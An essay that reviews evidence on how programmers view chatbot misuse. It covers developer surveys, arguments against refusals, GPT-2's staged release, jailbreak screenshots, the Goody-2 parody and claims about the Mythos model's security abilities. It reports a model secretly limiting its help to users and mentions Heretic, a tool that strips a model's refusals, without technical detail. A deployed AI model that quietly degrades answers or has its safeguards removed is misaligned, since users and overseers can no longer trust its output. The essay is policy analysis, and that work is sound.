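"Malicious use" in this study also refers to fairly modest problems that a developer might have to deal with at work, namely users stealing a model's training data or using a jailbreak to generate harmful content. The survey did not ask about pathogens. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 40% of them had only one or two years' experience in software engineering.

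*Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output* (Storer, 2025) reports on interviews by DORA, Google's research programme on software development. Eight software professionals were asked what worried them about AI at work apart from its accuracy. Four mentioned malicious use, such as malware and sophisticated phishing, while five mentioned data privacy and five the loss of their own skills. Several thought some malicious use was inevitable with any useful tool. Someone who believes this could take misuse seriously and still see no point in a chatbot's refusals, an attitude that is easy to mistake for dismissing the risk.

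Larger surveys of developers provide more evidence about jobs and accuracy than about misuse. The 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey had 7,258 respondents, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, the survey's organiser, Greif (2026), reports that job loss was the general AI risk that most concerned respondents. Military use also scored highly, and the environment was another significant worry. In a conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) said that when asked about problems with the tools themselves, respondents most often chose made-up or inaccurate answers.

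Military use is the closest of these to misuse, but it is a complaint more about governments than about individuals using chatbots. Greif points out that the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news while people were taking the survey. This fits the availability heuristic, and a month of headlines about a chatbot-assisted attack might have produced a different list.

Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show similar priorities. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that accuracy and security were the two main concerns about using AI agents at work in May 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the respondents, 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier and 44% that security was, down from 57% and 56% a year earlier. "Security" here presumably means the safety of the company's own code and data, so a developer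 could be very worried about it without considering misuse by terrorists.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of developers said AI was no threat to their jobs, down from 68% a year earlier (Tech Brew, 2025). The later web-development survey asked different people a different question, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

None of these surveys is representative of all developers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey and that the results may not represent developers worldwide. The organisers of the web-development survey say that it probably attracted people who already use and care about AI. A large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for the overrepresentation of keen users.

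No representative survey shows that most developers dismiss misuse, or that most worry about catastrophic misuse, because the published results cover other topics. In the small studies that asked about malicious use, or let participants bring it up, many took it seriously. The idea that programmers dismiss misuse comes mostly from arguments online.

### Knowledge, self-selection and employers

The best-documented split is between safety researchers and other AI experts. It has at least three possible explanations. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, worried people may choose to work on safety, or employers' interests may influence what their staff believe and say.

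Field's correlations are consistent with an effect of knowledge, but they don't show whether the knowledge came first. The national security survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that many respondents had needed to update their own predictions in the past few months. Nearly a quarter of respondents had served in government for 20 years or more, so they can't have chosen their careers because of chatbots. New information may have changed their minds. But 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and colleagues who thought the subject was overblown may never have got involved or answered the survey.

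Self-selection can produce very large gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and two years of progress in AI explain some of the tenfold difference, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend. Many in the audience had presumably read about the subject already, so knowledge may have played a part too.

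The main evidence that employers influence experts' views comes from the surveys by Pew and by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which researchers at companies trusted industry more or were more likely to think the public worries too much. Field's data add almost nothing, because although industry experts agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, only 14 industry experts seem to have been surveyed, and the difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

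Employers don't always influence discussion of AI risk in the way one would expect. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), staff at leading AI companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the dangers of self-improving AI. Academics described a sceptical culture, and one participant suggested that people in universities avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Safety researchers can face pressure from employers too, because an organisation founded to reduce the risks of AI has little reason to keep employing someone who decides they are negligible.

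*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined the causes of disputes over existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. About 40% of the disagreement came from different beliefs about cause and effect, 26% from different forecasts, and only 11% from different values. This gives some reason to hope that better evidence would help. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since someone who holds a view out of loyalty to an employer will still defend it with claims about facts.

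Surveys that question people only once can't separate these explanations. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating their survey to see how experts' judgments change as AI improves, which would help if researchers followed the same people. An even better opportunity would be a safety fellowship with more good applicants than places. If the organisers drew lots for some of the places, the winners and losers would start out equally worried on average, and any later difference between them would come from the fellowship. The explanations predict different results:

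| Comparison | If knowledge matters most | If self-selection matters most | If employers matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship applicants and other AI researchers, before the lottery | Similar, once prior reading is taken into account | Applicants far more worried | Similar among people with similar employers |
| Lottery winners and losers two years later | Winners more worried | Equally worried | Winners more worried only if more of them now work in safety |
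| The same researchers before and after moving from a university to an AI company | No change unless they learn something new | No change | Less worried about the company's products |

A fellowship provides friends and job prospects as well as knowledge, so researchers could also give some unsuccessful applicants the same reading and training without a place in the group. Job changes are harder to interpret because people may change employers after changing their minds. Surveying people several times before they move would show whether their views were already shifting. Researchers could also ask some people to answer anonymously and others under their own names. If only the named answers match the employer's position, the employer is influencing what people say more than what they believe.

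The questions would need to be about misuse. For example, a researcher could ask safety researchers, virologists and programmers the same question about how much a current chatbot would improve the chances of someone with a biology degree but no laboratory making a dangerous virus.

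## The arguments technical users make against misuse concerns

Programmers who find worries about misuse silly have mostly made their case in forum threads, comments and blog posts. These sources contain the arguments but are a poor guide to how many people accept them.

Suppose that 10% of a forum's readers dismiss the danger and are ten times as likely to comment as everyone else. They will write

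(0.10 × 10) / (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 53%

of the comments, so a visitor could easily mistake a small minority for the majority. Votes then decide which comments the visitor sees first, and a good joke often gets more of them than a careful paragraph. Zhu and colleagues point out other limits in their analysis of Reddit posts. They had no demographic information about the people who wrote them, and each community's norms affected which concerns gained attention. On the other hand, they think anonymity probably made people more candid. But their posts came from forums for worried users, so the analysis says little about programmers who dismiss misuse.

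Five arguments come up repeatedly. Each combines a factual claim with a value judgment, and a person can accept either one without the other.

| Argument | Claim about the facts | Judgment about values |
|---|---|---|
| The information is already public | A chatbot adds little to what a library or search engine provides | People should be free to learn what is already public |
| Text is not action | An answer hurts nobody until someone acts on it, and the authorities can deal with the act | People should answer for what they do, not for what they read |
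| Attackers will use an open model | Models without safeguards are good enough, and easy enough to obtain | Ordinary users shouldn't put up with a rule that attackers can evade |
| "Safety" protects the company | Companies refuse requests mainly to avoid bad publicity or to promote their own politics | A few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask |
| Alarm is marketing | Companies exaggerate the danger to look powerful or to win rules that hurt their rivals | Nobody should have to give up freedoms on a salesman's word |

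### The information is already public

This argument works best for recipes, since chemistry textbooks explain how to make many drugs and explosives. Forum users also often cite the atomic bomb. Physicists published the basic principles decades ago, but a bomb-maker would still need enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, and governments watch for anyone who tries to build one.

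Some specialists agree, including Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that if the model never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to leak, and a filter for nuclear questions achieves nothing.

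Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, a program that removes a model's trained refusals. He takes a similar view of AI in general, describing it in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. On this view, criminals use AI as they use other tools.

The best reply is that a chatbot does more than retrieve information. Elloi (2026) makes this point in *Censorship 2.0*, a Substack essay published in May, despite having no sympathy for AI companies, whose talk of safety Elloi considers mostly a defence of monopoly. Elloi calls the comparison with a public library strong but incomplete, because library users have to find the right books, understand them and work out how to apply them, whereas a chatbot does much of that work. For example, someone using a programming book needs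 months to learn to do what a model can do in seconds.

Programmers have seen for themselves how a chatbot differs from a search engine. The documentation for most programming languages was free online long before ChatGPT, yet many programmers now pay for a chatbot because it can tell them what is wrong with their own code. Someone who finds this useful can't also argue that a chatbot is only a search engine. Chatbots may be less useful in a laboratory, where the model can't run the experiment and a mistake may take weeks to show up.

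The argument is therefore much weaker for troubleshooting than for recipes. A recipe is the same for everyone, but advice on a failed experiment depends on what the person did, so they can't look it up in a library. Forum users sometimes cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, as proof that chemical and biological weapons are hard to make. The sect had money and scientifically trained members, yet its repeated attempts to use anthrax as a weapon failed. Those failures show that published information wasn't enough, but they also suggest that the sect lacked the practical know-how that safety researchers fear a chatbot could provide.

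Neither side can settle by analogy whether chatbots provide this uplift. If trials showed that chatbots add almost nothing even to troubleshooting, the argument would hold for biology as well as for recipes.

Carlini (2025) offers another reply in *Are large language models worth it?* He suspects that some specialists in biology could already make a dangerous virus. Society relies on the training that gives them this ability to also teach them why not to use it. If a model supplied the skill, someone who wanted to cause havoc would no longer need the training. Carlini is a computer-security researcher at Anthropic and tells readers that he would benefit financially from the success of language models.

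### Text is not action

The developer Eric Hartford gave an early statement of this view in *Uncensored Models*. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, adding that his toaster, car and knife don't argue with him. His argument is about ownership and control, so it concerns values more than danger. Someone could agree with him even if uncensored models did moderate harm.

The case against refusing alarming questions is stronger when it rests on users' interest in finding things out, since a chatbot has no right to free speech. Most people who ask such questions have innocent reasons. A novelist may need a plausible poisoning, and a parent may want to know how strangers on the internet win a child's trust. If the company refuses them all because one person in a million might hurt someone, it treats a very large number of people as suspects, even though police and courts can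 deal with the one who does something wrong.

Carlini accepts much of this. He would never restrict access to hammers or debuggers, which developers use to find faults in code, although criminals use debuggers to work out how to attack software. But he supports rules on uranium, even though it is only an element, because the possible harm is so great. In November 2025 language models still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to promise never to see one as comparable to a weapon.

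Uranium is a useful comparison because it shows when punishing acts isn't enough. The threat of prison works tolerably well against burglary because it deters most people, and society survives the burglaries that happen anyway. It doesn't help much against a deliberate pandemic, because the attacker may not expect to live and an arrest doesn't stop the virus from spreading. Societies therefore control some earlier steps, even when most of the people affected are harmless. For example, pharmacies in many countries limit sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that people can turn into methamphetamine, though nearly all buyers only want to treat a cold.

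A defender of free inquiry can reply that pseudoephedrine and uranium are materials, not information. Governments could control the equipment and ingredients for biological weapons without restricting text, which would inconvenience far fewer people. This is a serious alternative, though how well it would work depends on whether attackers could get around the controls. It would help much less against cyberattacks, because the attacker already has a computer and the text a model produces may be the program that does the damage.

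The factual half of the argument is also out of date for AI agents. An agent that writes a program, runs it on somebody else's server and corrects it when it fails does more than produce text. The person who gave the instruction is still responsible, but after the model answers, there may be no further human act that the police could prevent before the harm occurs.

### Attackers will use an open model

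Anyone can download an open-weight model and use a program like Heretic to remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report*, cited by NPR, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the most capable closed ones. Refusals would then mostly affect honest people, because a determined attacker could switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

The claim that a terrorist could just use an open model is an argument against refusals, but it gives no reason to think misuse is unlikely. If a terrorist can get the same help from a model that never refuses, misuse is more dangerous than it would be if closed models were the only source. Someone who also says that chatbots couldn't help a terrorist is making a separate argument, because the open model only matters if chatbots can help.

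How much harm refusals prevent depends partly on whom they deter. In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year consider using a chatbot to attack others. Sixty give up when it refuses, and the other 40 install an open model. If those 40 are more patient and skilled, they might account for 95% of the expected harm. Refusals would then stop 60% of the would-be attackers but prevent only 5% of the harm. The two percentages would probably be closer for harassment and petty fraud, where the damage is spread over many casual offenders.

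Installing an open model is easier for programmers than for most people. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, favours people running small models on their own computers but admits that this is still difficult. Users have to find out which models fit their hardware, choose between compressed versions, and pick the software to run them. Anyone who can make a virus could presumably manage this. But a chatbot would most help people who can't make one yet, and some of them may also be bad with computers.

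Raffel, who supports open models, is more concerned about their malicious use than about the difficulty of running them. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison also worried about misuse, though he leaned towards open-source AI because it felt wrong to him for a few giant companies to control the technology. He warned that scammers could use language models to make people fall in love with them and steal their money on a massive scale.

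The remaining disagreement is about how much a delay of less than a year helps. In cybersecurity it could help a lot. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos was dangerously good at finding security flaws, it gave selected companies access first so that they could fix the worst problems before attackers had anything similar. Biological defences generally take longer to build, so a short delay may help less there.

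Carlini suggests that people write down in advance what would change their minds. His example is a promise to support open models as long as they can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A programmer who believes models will never be able to do this loses nothing by making the promise, and if they ever can, the programmer will find it harder to argue that it doesn't count.

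### "Safety" protects the company

Some technical users accept that AI could be dangerous but don't believe that most refusals have anything to do with that danger. A commenter called ekj drew this distinction in "Much ado about \*censored\*", posted on 7 May 2023 on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. ekj contrasted the attempt to prevent runaway AI with ChatGPT's refusal to discuss a topic because a big American company thinks controversy could hurt its shareholders. Good open-source models would limit this, since dissatisfied users could switch to them.

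Another commenter, roc, replied the same day that there is a lot in between. Companies also want to avoid helping people hack computers, make poison or talk others into suicide, and roc didn't think having no guardrails at all sounded good. Roc added that deciding where to put guardrails is awkward, and that many people who don't trust companies to do it don't trust governments either.

The suspicion is sometimes justified. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quoted the card's statement that Claude would now be less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models can speed up their own development. But its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, so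 the restriction also suited its business. Worse, Claude would not tell users when it was limiting its help.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *11th June 2026*, welcomed this but thought the company should drop such refusals. A programmer who learns that a company was willing to secretly give worse answers has good reason to wonder about its other safeguards. But the episode is evidence only about this one restriction, and the company may have a different reason for restricting pathogen questions.

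A company that cared only about its image would refuse whatever looks bad in a screenshot but answer dull questions about laboratory technique or old software. If it were worried about catastrophic misuse, it would restrict some of those dull questions too, even though this annoys paying customers. Anthropic concedes that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad, and Carlini says that both Anthropic and OpenAI screen most or all conversations for help with biological weapons. Concern for image alone doesn't explain these measures very well, unless the companies are thinking of the publicity after an attack.

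The political version of the complaint is easier to test. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) presents a method for comparing how models from different parts of the world describe political figures in the six official UN languages. It counts explicit refusals as "hard censorship" and the silent omission of important points as "soft censorship". Soft censorship is harder for users to detect because an incomplete answer looks much like a complete one. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) similarly treats political censorship as a distinct type of refusal. If researchers found that a model always left out a president's scandals, that would be good evidence of political bias, but it would not be evidence about how the model answers virology questions.

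People can worry about political control and misuse at the same time. Carlini describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinion of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict before giving its own. The developers said they hadn't intended this and had fixed it. Carlini still fears that the owner of a popular model could push one person's views on hundreds of millions of users. He also fears biological weapons.

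Critics of refusals don't always explain why a particular refusal is bad. *Public facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues among other things that refusals damage the standing of safety research. One commenter objected that the post relied on the principle that censorship is bad, without explaining what is wrong with stopping a model from producing slurs or violent threats. People on Twitter had already manipulated a bot meant to discuss remote work into threatening violence. Someone can think it reasonable for a company to prevent such threats and still object to refusals on politics or history.

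### Alarm is marketing

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company getting the government to write rules in its favour. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

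After Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", the company's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

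Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports a different charge, made after Mythos was announced. The head of OpenAI accused Anthropic of frightening people to sell the model. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. If self-interest were enough to discredit a claim about danger, their claims would fail along with Anthropic's.

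The claim that companies gain from alarm is plausible, but it doesn't show how dangerous their products are. A rule can favour large companies and also protect people. For example, clinical trials cost more than most small firms can afford, but they keep some harmful drugs off the market. When a company stands to gain from a warning, researchers have reason to look for evidence from someone else.

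A company that talks up the danger of its products also risks government restrictions, not just ridicule. On 12 June 2026, citing national security, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to switch both models off for all customers. Access began returning on 1 July, almost three weeks later, after the government lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). This doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were sincere, because a marketing strategy can backfire.

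The order also reversed the company's incentives. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government appeared to have learned of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known security flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Programmers make much the same argument about drug recipes. Anthropic's argument could well be correct, but with its best models offline, the company had as much reason to play down a danger as it previously had to advertise one.

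The most useful evidence comes from people who have checked the claims. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes how someone with access to Mythos used it in May to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

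Later results also suggest that Anthropic's tools overstate what they find. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported that the company's scanning service had sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were real bugs but not security problems, although the project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

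Curl is a hard test, however. Developers have been auditing it for years, and other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the months before the Mythos scan, so most of the easy flaws had already been fixed. Stenberg acknowledged that this was only one project and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. He saw no sign that it was much better than earlier tools, but he thought all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could now find them.

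Stenberg's doubts about Mythos are little comfort to anyone worried about cyberattacks. If many models can find security flaws, withholding one model from the public achieves less, and attackers have more models to choose from. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history by May 2026. By November, Stenberg and his colleagues had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. Some of the increase may come from more people looking, but he says security researchers now use AI extensively, and attackers can scan the same code.

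## Public demonstrations of chatbot misuse, and why they look trivial

Stenberg could judge the reports about curl because his team had the code and could check every supposed flaw. Most people have to judge the danger of chatbots from examples that somebody chose to publish, such as a screenshot of a recipe or a few bugs in a company's announcement. These examples tend to look harmless, partly because responsible people don't publish the harmful ones.

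### GPT-2

One early dispute over misuse concerned GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, rather than a chatbot. OpenAI introduced it in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The company published some impressive samples but released only a much smaller version of the model, because it worried that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

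The GPT-2 samples that OpenAI published did not show catastrophic misuse, and OpenAI admitted that it had chosen them by hand. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Readers could see that the best samples were fluent, but they had to imagine how fluent text would hurt anyone.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had already made it possible to fake pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

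OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported finding no malicious use of the released versions in the first months. By then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

After nine months, OpenAI released the full model too. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave a version half the size. Terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

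GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. The evidence isn't conclusive, since spammers don't reveal which program wrote their spam, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The kinds of harm OpenAI listed were realistic, and AI-generated media now cause harm, though the models responsible are far more capable than GPT-2.

### The drug or bomb recipe

Once chatbots became popular, people usually demonstrated misuse by getting one to explain how to make an illegal drug or a bomb, then posting a screenshot. A TechCrunch article reposted by beSpacific used napalm to illustrate the limits companies set in 2024. A user could safely ask about napalm's history, but a chatbot would usually refuse to explain how to make it at home.

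Dangerous recipes are convenient for public demonstrations of chatbot misuse. Most people know that a chatbot isn't supposed to provide one, so a screenshot is clear evidence that a safeguard failed. A journalist can recognise a bomb recipe but probably can't tell good advice about virology from nonsense. Whoever posts the screenshot can also point out that the information was already in a library.

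As with the padlock example, the screenshot doesn't show whether the same trick would work on a request for a pathogen. Some people discuss these examples purely as tests of whether a model can be controlled. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested a test that would be useful even to someone who isn't worried about car theft: check whether a model would explain how to hot-wire a car, remove whatever training data made this more likely, and train the model again.

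Some people who worried about AI risk thought their own side was making too much of these tricks. Around the time ChatGPT became popular, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many such users, objected to calling the tricks misalignment, in which a model pursues something its makers didn't intend. The author argued that when a user gets a model to explain how to make a bomb, the model is doing what the user wants, so this is misuse. People also get tricked into acting against their values, and the author would still call a grandmother "aligned" if a con artist fooled her.

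The author also guessed that OpenAI didn't care much about bomb recipes and mainly wanted to keep embarrassing text out of ordinary conversations. If so, a trick that took many attempts to work was weak evidence that the company was incompetent. The author worried that AI developers would remember the mockery and stop listening to safety advocates, even when the advocates had something important to say.

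Several readers disagreed. One replied that if a model does what its developer trained it not to do, it is misaligned with the developer, whatever the user wants. Another thought that chatbots should meet the standards of software security, because attackers can anonymously try a huge number of tricks on a chatbot but not on a grandmother. Others cared about how much effort a trick took, and argued that a model has a real problem if mild provocation is enough.

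For misuse, the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, which the readers raised, matters more than the label. A safeguard that fails only after days of work will stop most casual users, but it may not stop someone prepared to spend months on a virus. The guess about motives is also less convincing now that companies screen conversations for help with biological weapons. With this extra screening, a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe might still block a question about a pathogen.

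Minor demonstrations don't always reassure people. The jailbreak that apparently led to the US government's order against Fable 5 looked minor to Anthropic, but officials may have been responding to its signal value or to information they didn't publish.

### Why the public sees harmless examples

If a researcher gets a chatbot to give real help with making a dangerous virus, publishing the conversation would give the same help to everyone who read it. The researcher can tell the company privately but needs a less dangerous example for a public talk, such as a drug recipe, so the audience never sees the virus conversation.

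An invented calculation shows how much this filter matters. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is dangerous, meaning that it could substantially help a person cause a catastrophe. Then they see a trivial demonstration. If people published whatever they found, a dangerous model would usually lead to a frightening demonstration, so the chance of seeing a trivial one might be only 0.2. For a model that isn't dangerous, it might be 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

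(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

The demonstration is strongly reassuring. But if people always withhold dangerous results and show something trivial instead, the chance of seeing a trivial demonstration is 0.9 in both cases:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%.

The demonstration now provides no evidence either way. In practice, people might withhold most dangerous results but not all of them:

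| Dangerous results withheld | Chance of a trivial demonstration if the model is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | Belief that it is dangerous, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 46% |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |

Someone who doesn't know about the filter will become more confident with every example that chatbots are harmless. With the figures in the first row, three independent trivial demonstrations would reduce a 50% belief that they are harmful to about 1%. A programmer who has seen hundreds of silly screenshots could feel almost certain that chatbots are harmless without having seen any evidence about the dangerous requests.

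The fact that dangerous results are withheld doesn't justify alarm either. If they are always withheld, someone who put the risk of serious harm at 1% before seeing the trivial demonstrations should still put it at 1% afterward. But nobody could withhold a successful attack that killed thousands of people, so the absence of such attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low.

How long people must withhold a result depends on the harm it could cause. Newspapers can print offensive text immediately, perhaps with a few letters removed. A security researcher can describe a software flaw once users have had time to install a fix. Instructions for making a pathogen may never become safe to publish, because nobody can fix weaknesses in human biology as easily as flaws in software.

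### Silly refusals and Goody-2

People also share examples of chatbots refusing harmless questions. In February 2024 Brain, a Los Angeles art studio, responded to such refusals with Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses everything. GOODY-2's page *The world's most responsible AI model* shows the chatbot declining to add two and two because the answer might show bias towards human ideas about numbers. Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* quotes a *Wired* report in which the chatbot wouldn't explain why the sky is blue because the answer might lead somebody to stare at the sun.

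In *GOODY-2*, Lacher, one of the chatbot's creators, says Goody-2 responded to over half a million messages in two weeks. Slashdot's *Pranksters Mock AI-Safety Guardrails with New Chatbot 'Goody-2'* quotes Lacher as saying that Brain had noticed how hard it was for AI companies to balance responsibility with usefulness, and decided to forget about usefulness.

People drew different lessons from the joke. Hackaday's *Meet GOODY-2, the World's Most Responsible and Least Helpful AI* (2024), written for people who like to build and modify technology, treated over-refusals as a side effect of a difficult engineering problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Meet Goody-2, the World's Most Responsible AI Chatbot* argued that political correctness had gone too far. A parody can't show how often real chatbots refuse harmless questions, and both readings are compatible with almost any refusal rate.

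The refusals that people post from real chatbots are better evidence, but they are also a selected sample. People have less reason to post sensible refusals because they aren't funny, and someone who has asked for help with a weapon is unlikely to post the conversation. If 95% of a chatbot's refusals are justified, but users post one in 100 of the unjustified ones and one in 10,000 of the justified ones, about 84% of the posted refusals will be unjustified.

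If users ask only harmless questions, every refusal they see is a false alarm. They may reasonably conclude that refusals don't indicate whether a question is dangerous, but they would be wrong to infer that nobody else asks dangerous questions.

A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which called public-facing censorship "safety theater", warned about this loss of credibility. It argued that if companies described blocking nudity and rude words as "AI safety", the public would come to dismiss safety researchers' warnings as false alarms. According to the essay, OpenAI was then best known on safety for withholding GPT-2 and for banning realistic faces from its image generator. The essay urged companies to admit when they were refusing a request for fear of being sued, arguing that people resent this less than being told that a company knows what is best for them. It also recommended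 separate terms for preventing offence and preventing catastrophe.

The essay's evidence about public opinion was a handful of posts on Twitter. Readers on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, pointed out that none had reached 1,000 likes, and one said it was easy to find twice as many posts arguing the opposite. Another noted that social media companies already used "safety" for their rules on pornography and racism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader doubted that refusals had much effect on the reputation of safety research, because the conflict between people worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe long predated them.

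The essay's author suggested removing unwanted material during training where possible, since users would find this less oppressive than visible refusals. A LessWrong reader raised a more serious objection, calling this a way to censor chatbots without users noticing, and wanted companies to make the censorship blatant so that users could trust them. The outcry over Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 in 2026 suggests that the reader was right, at least about programmers.

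### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company didn't plan to make generally available. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models.

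*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to find a way to take over a program overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack.

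However, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the thousands of flaws, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe the rest, and readers couldn't check most of them. They discussed three in detail. One let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old but not critical. Mythos couldn't turn the third into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues also reported worse flaws, including one in the operating system FreeBSD that gave a stranger full control of a machine.

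Reactions varied even among people with similar expertise. Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quoted a sceptic who thought the model sounded overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate it. OpenAI's chief executive called it fear-based marketing. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi, a blogger who worries about AI risk, wrote that people "were warned, but refused to believe". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, whose organisation had made a video about the dangers, was "50/50" on the question.

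Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities that people had mixed together in the argument. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to do something the program shouldn't allow.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal based on results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

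The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and thought the main improvement might be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

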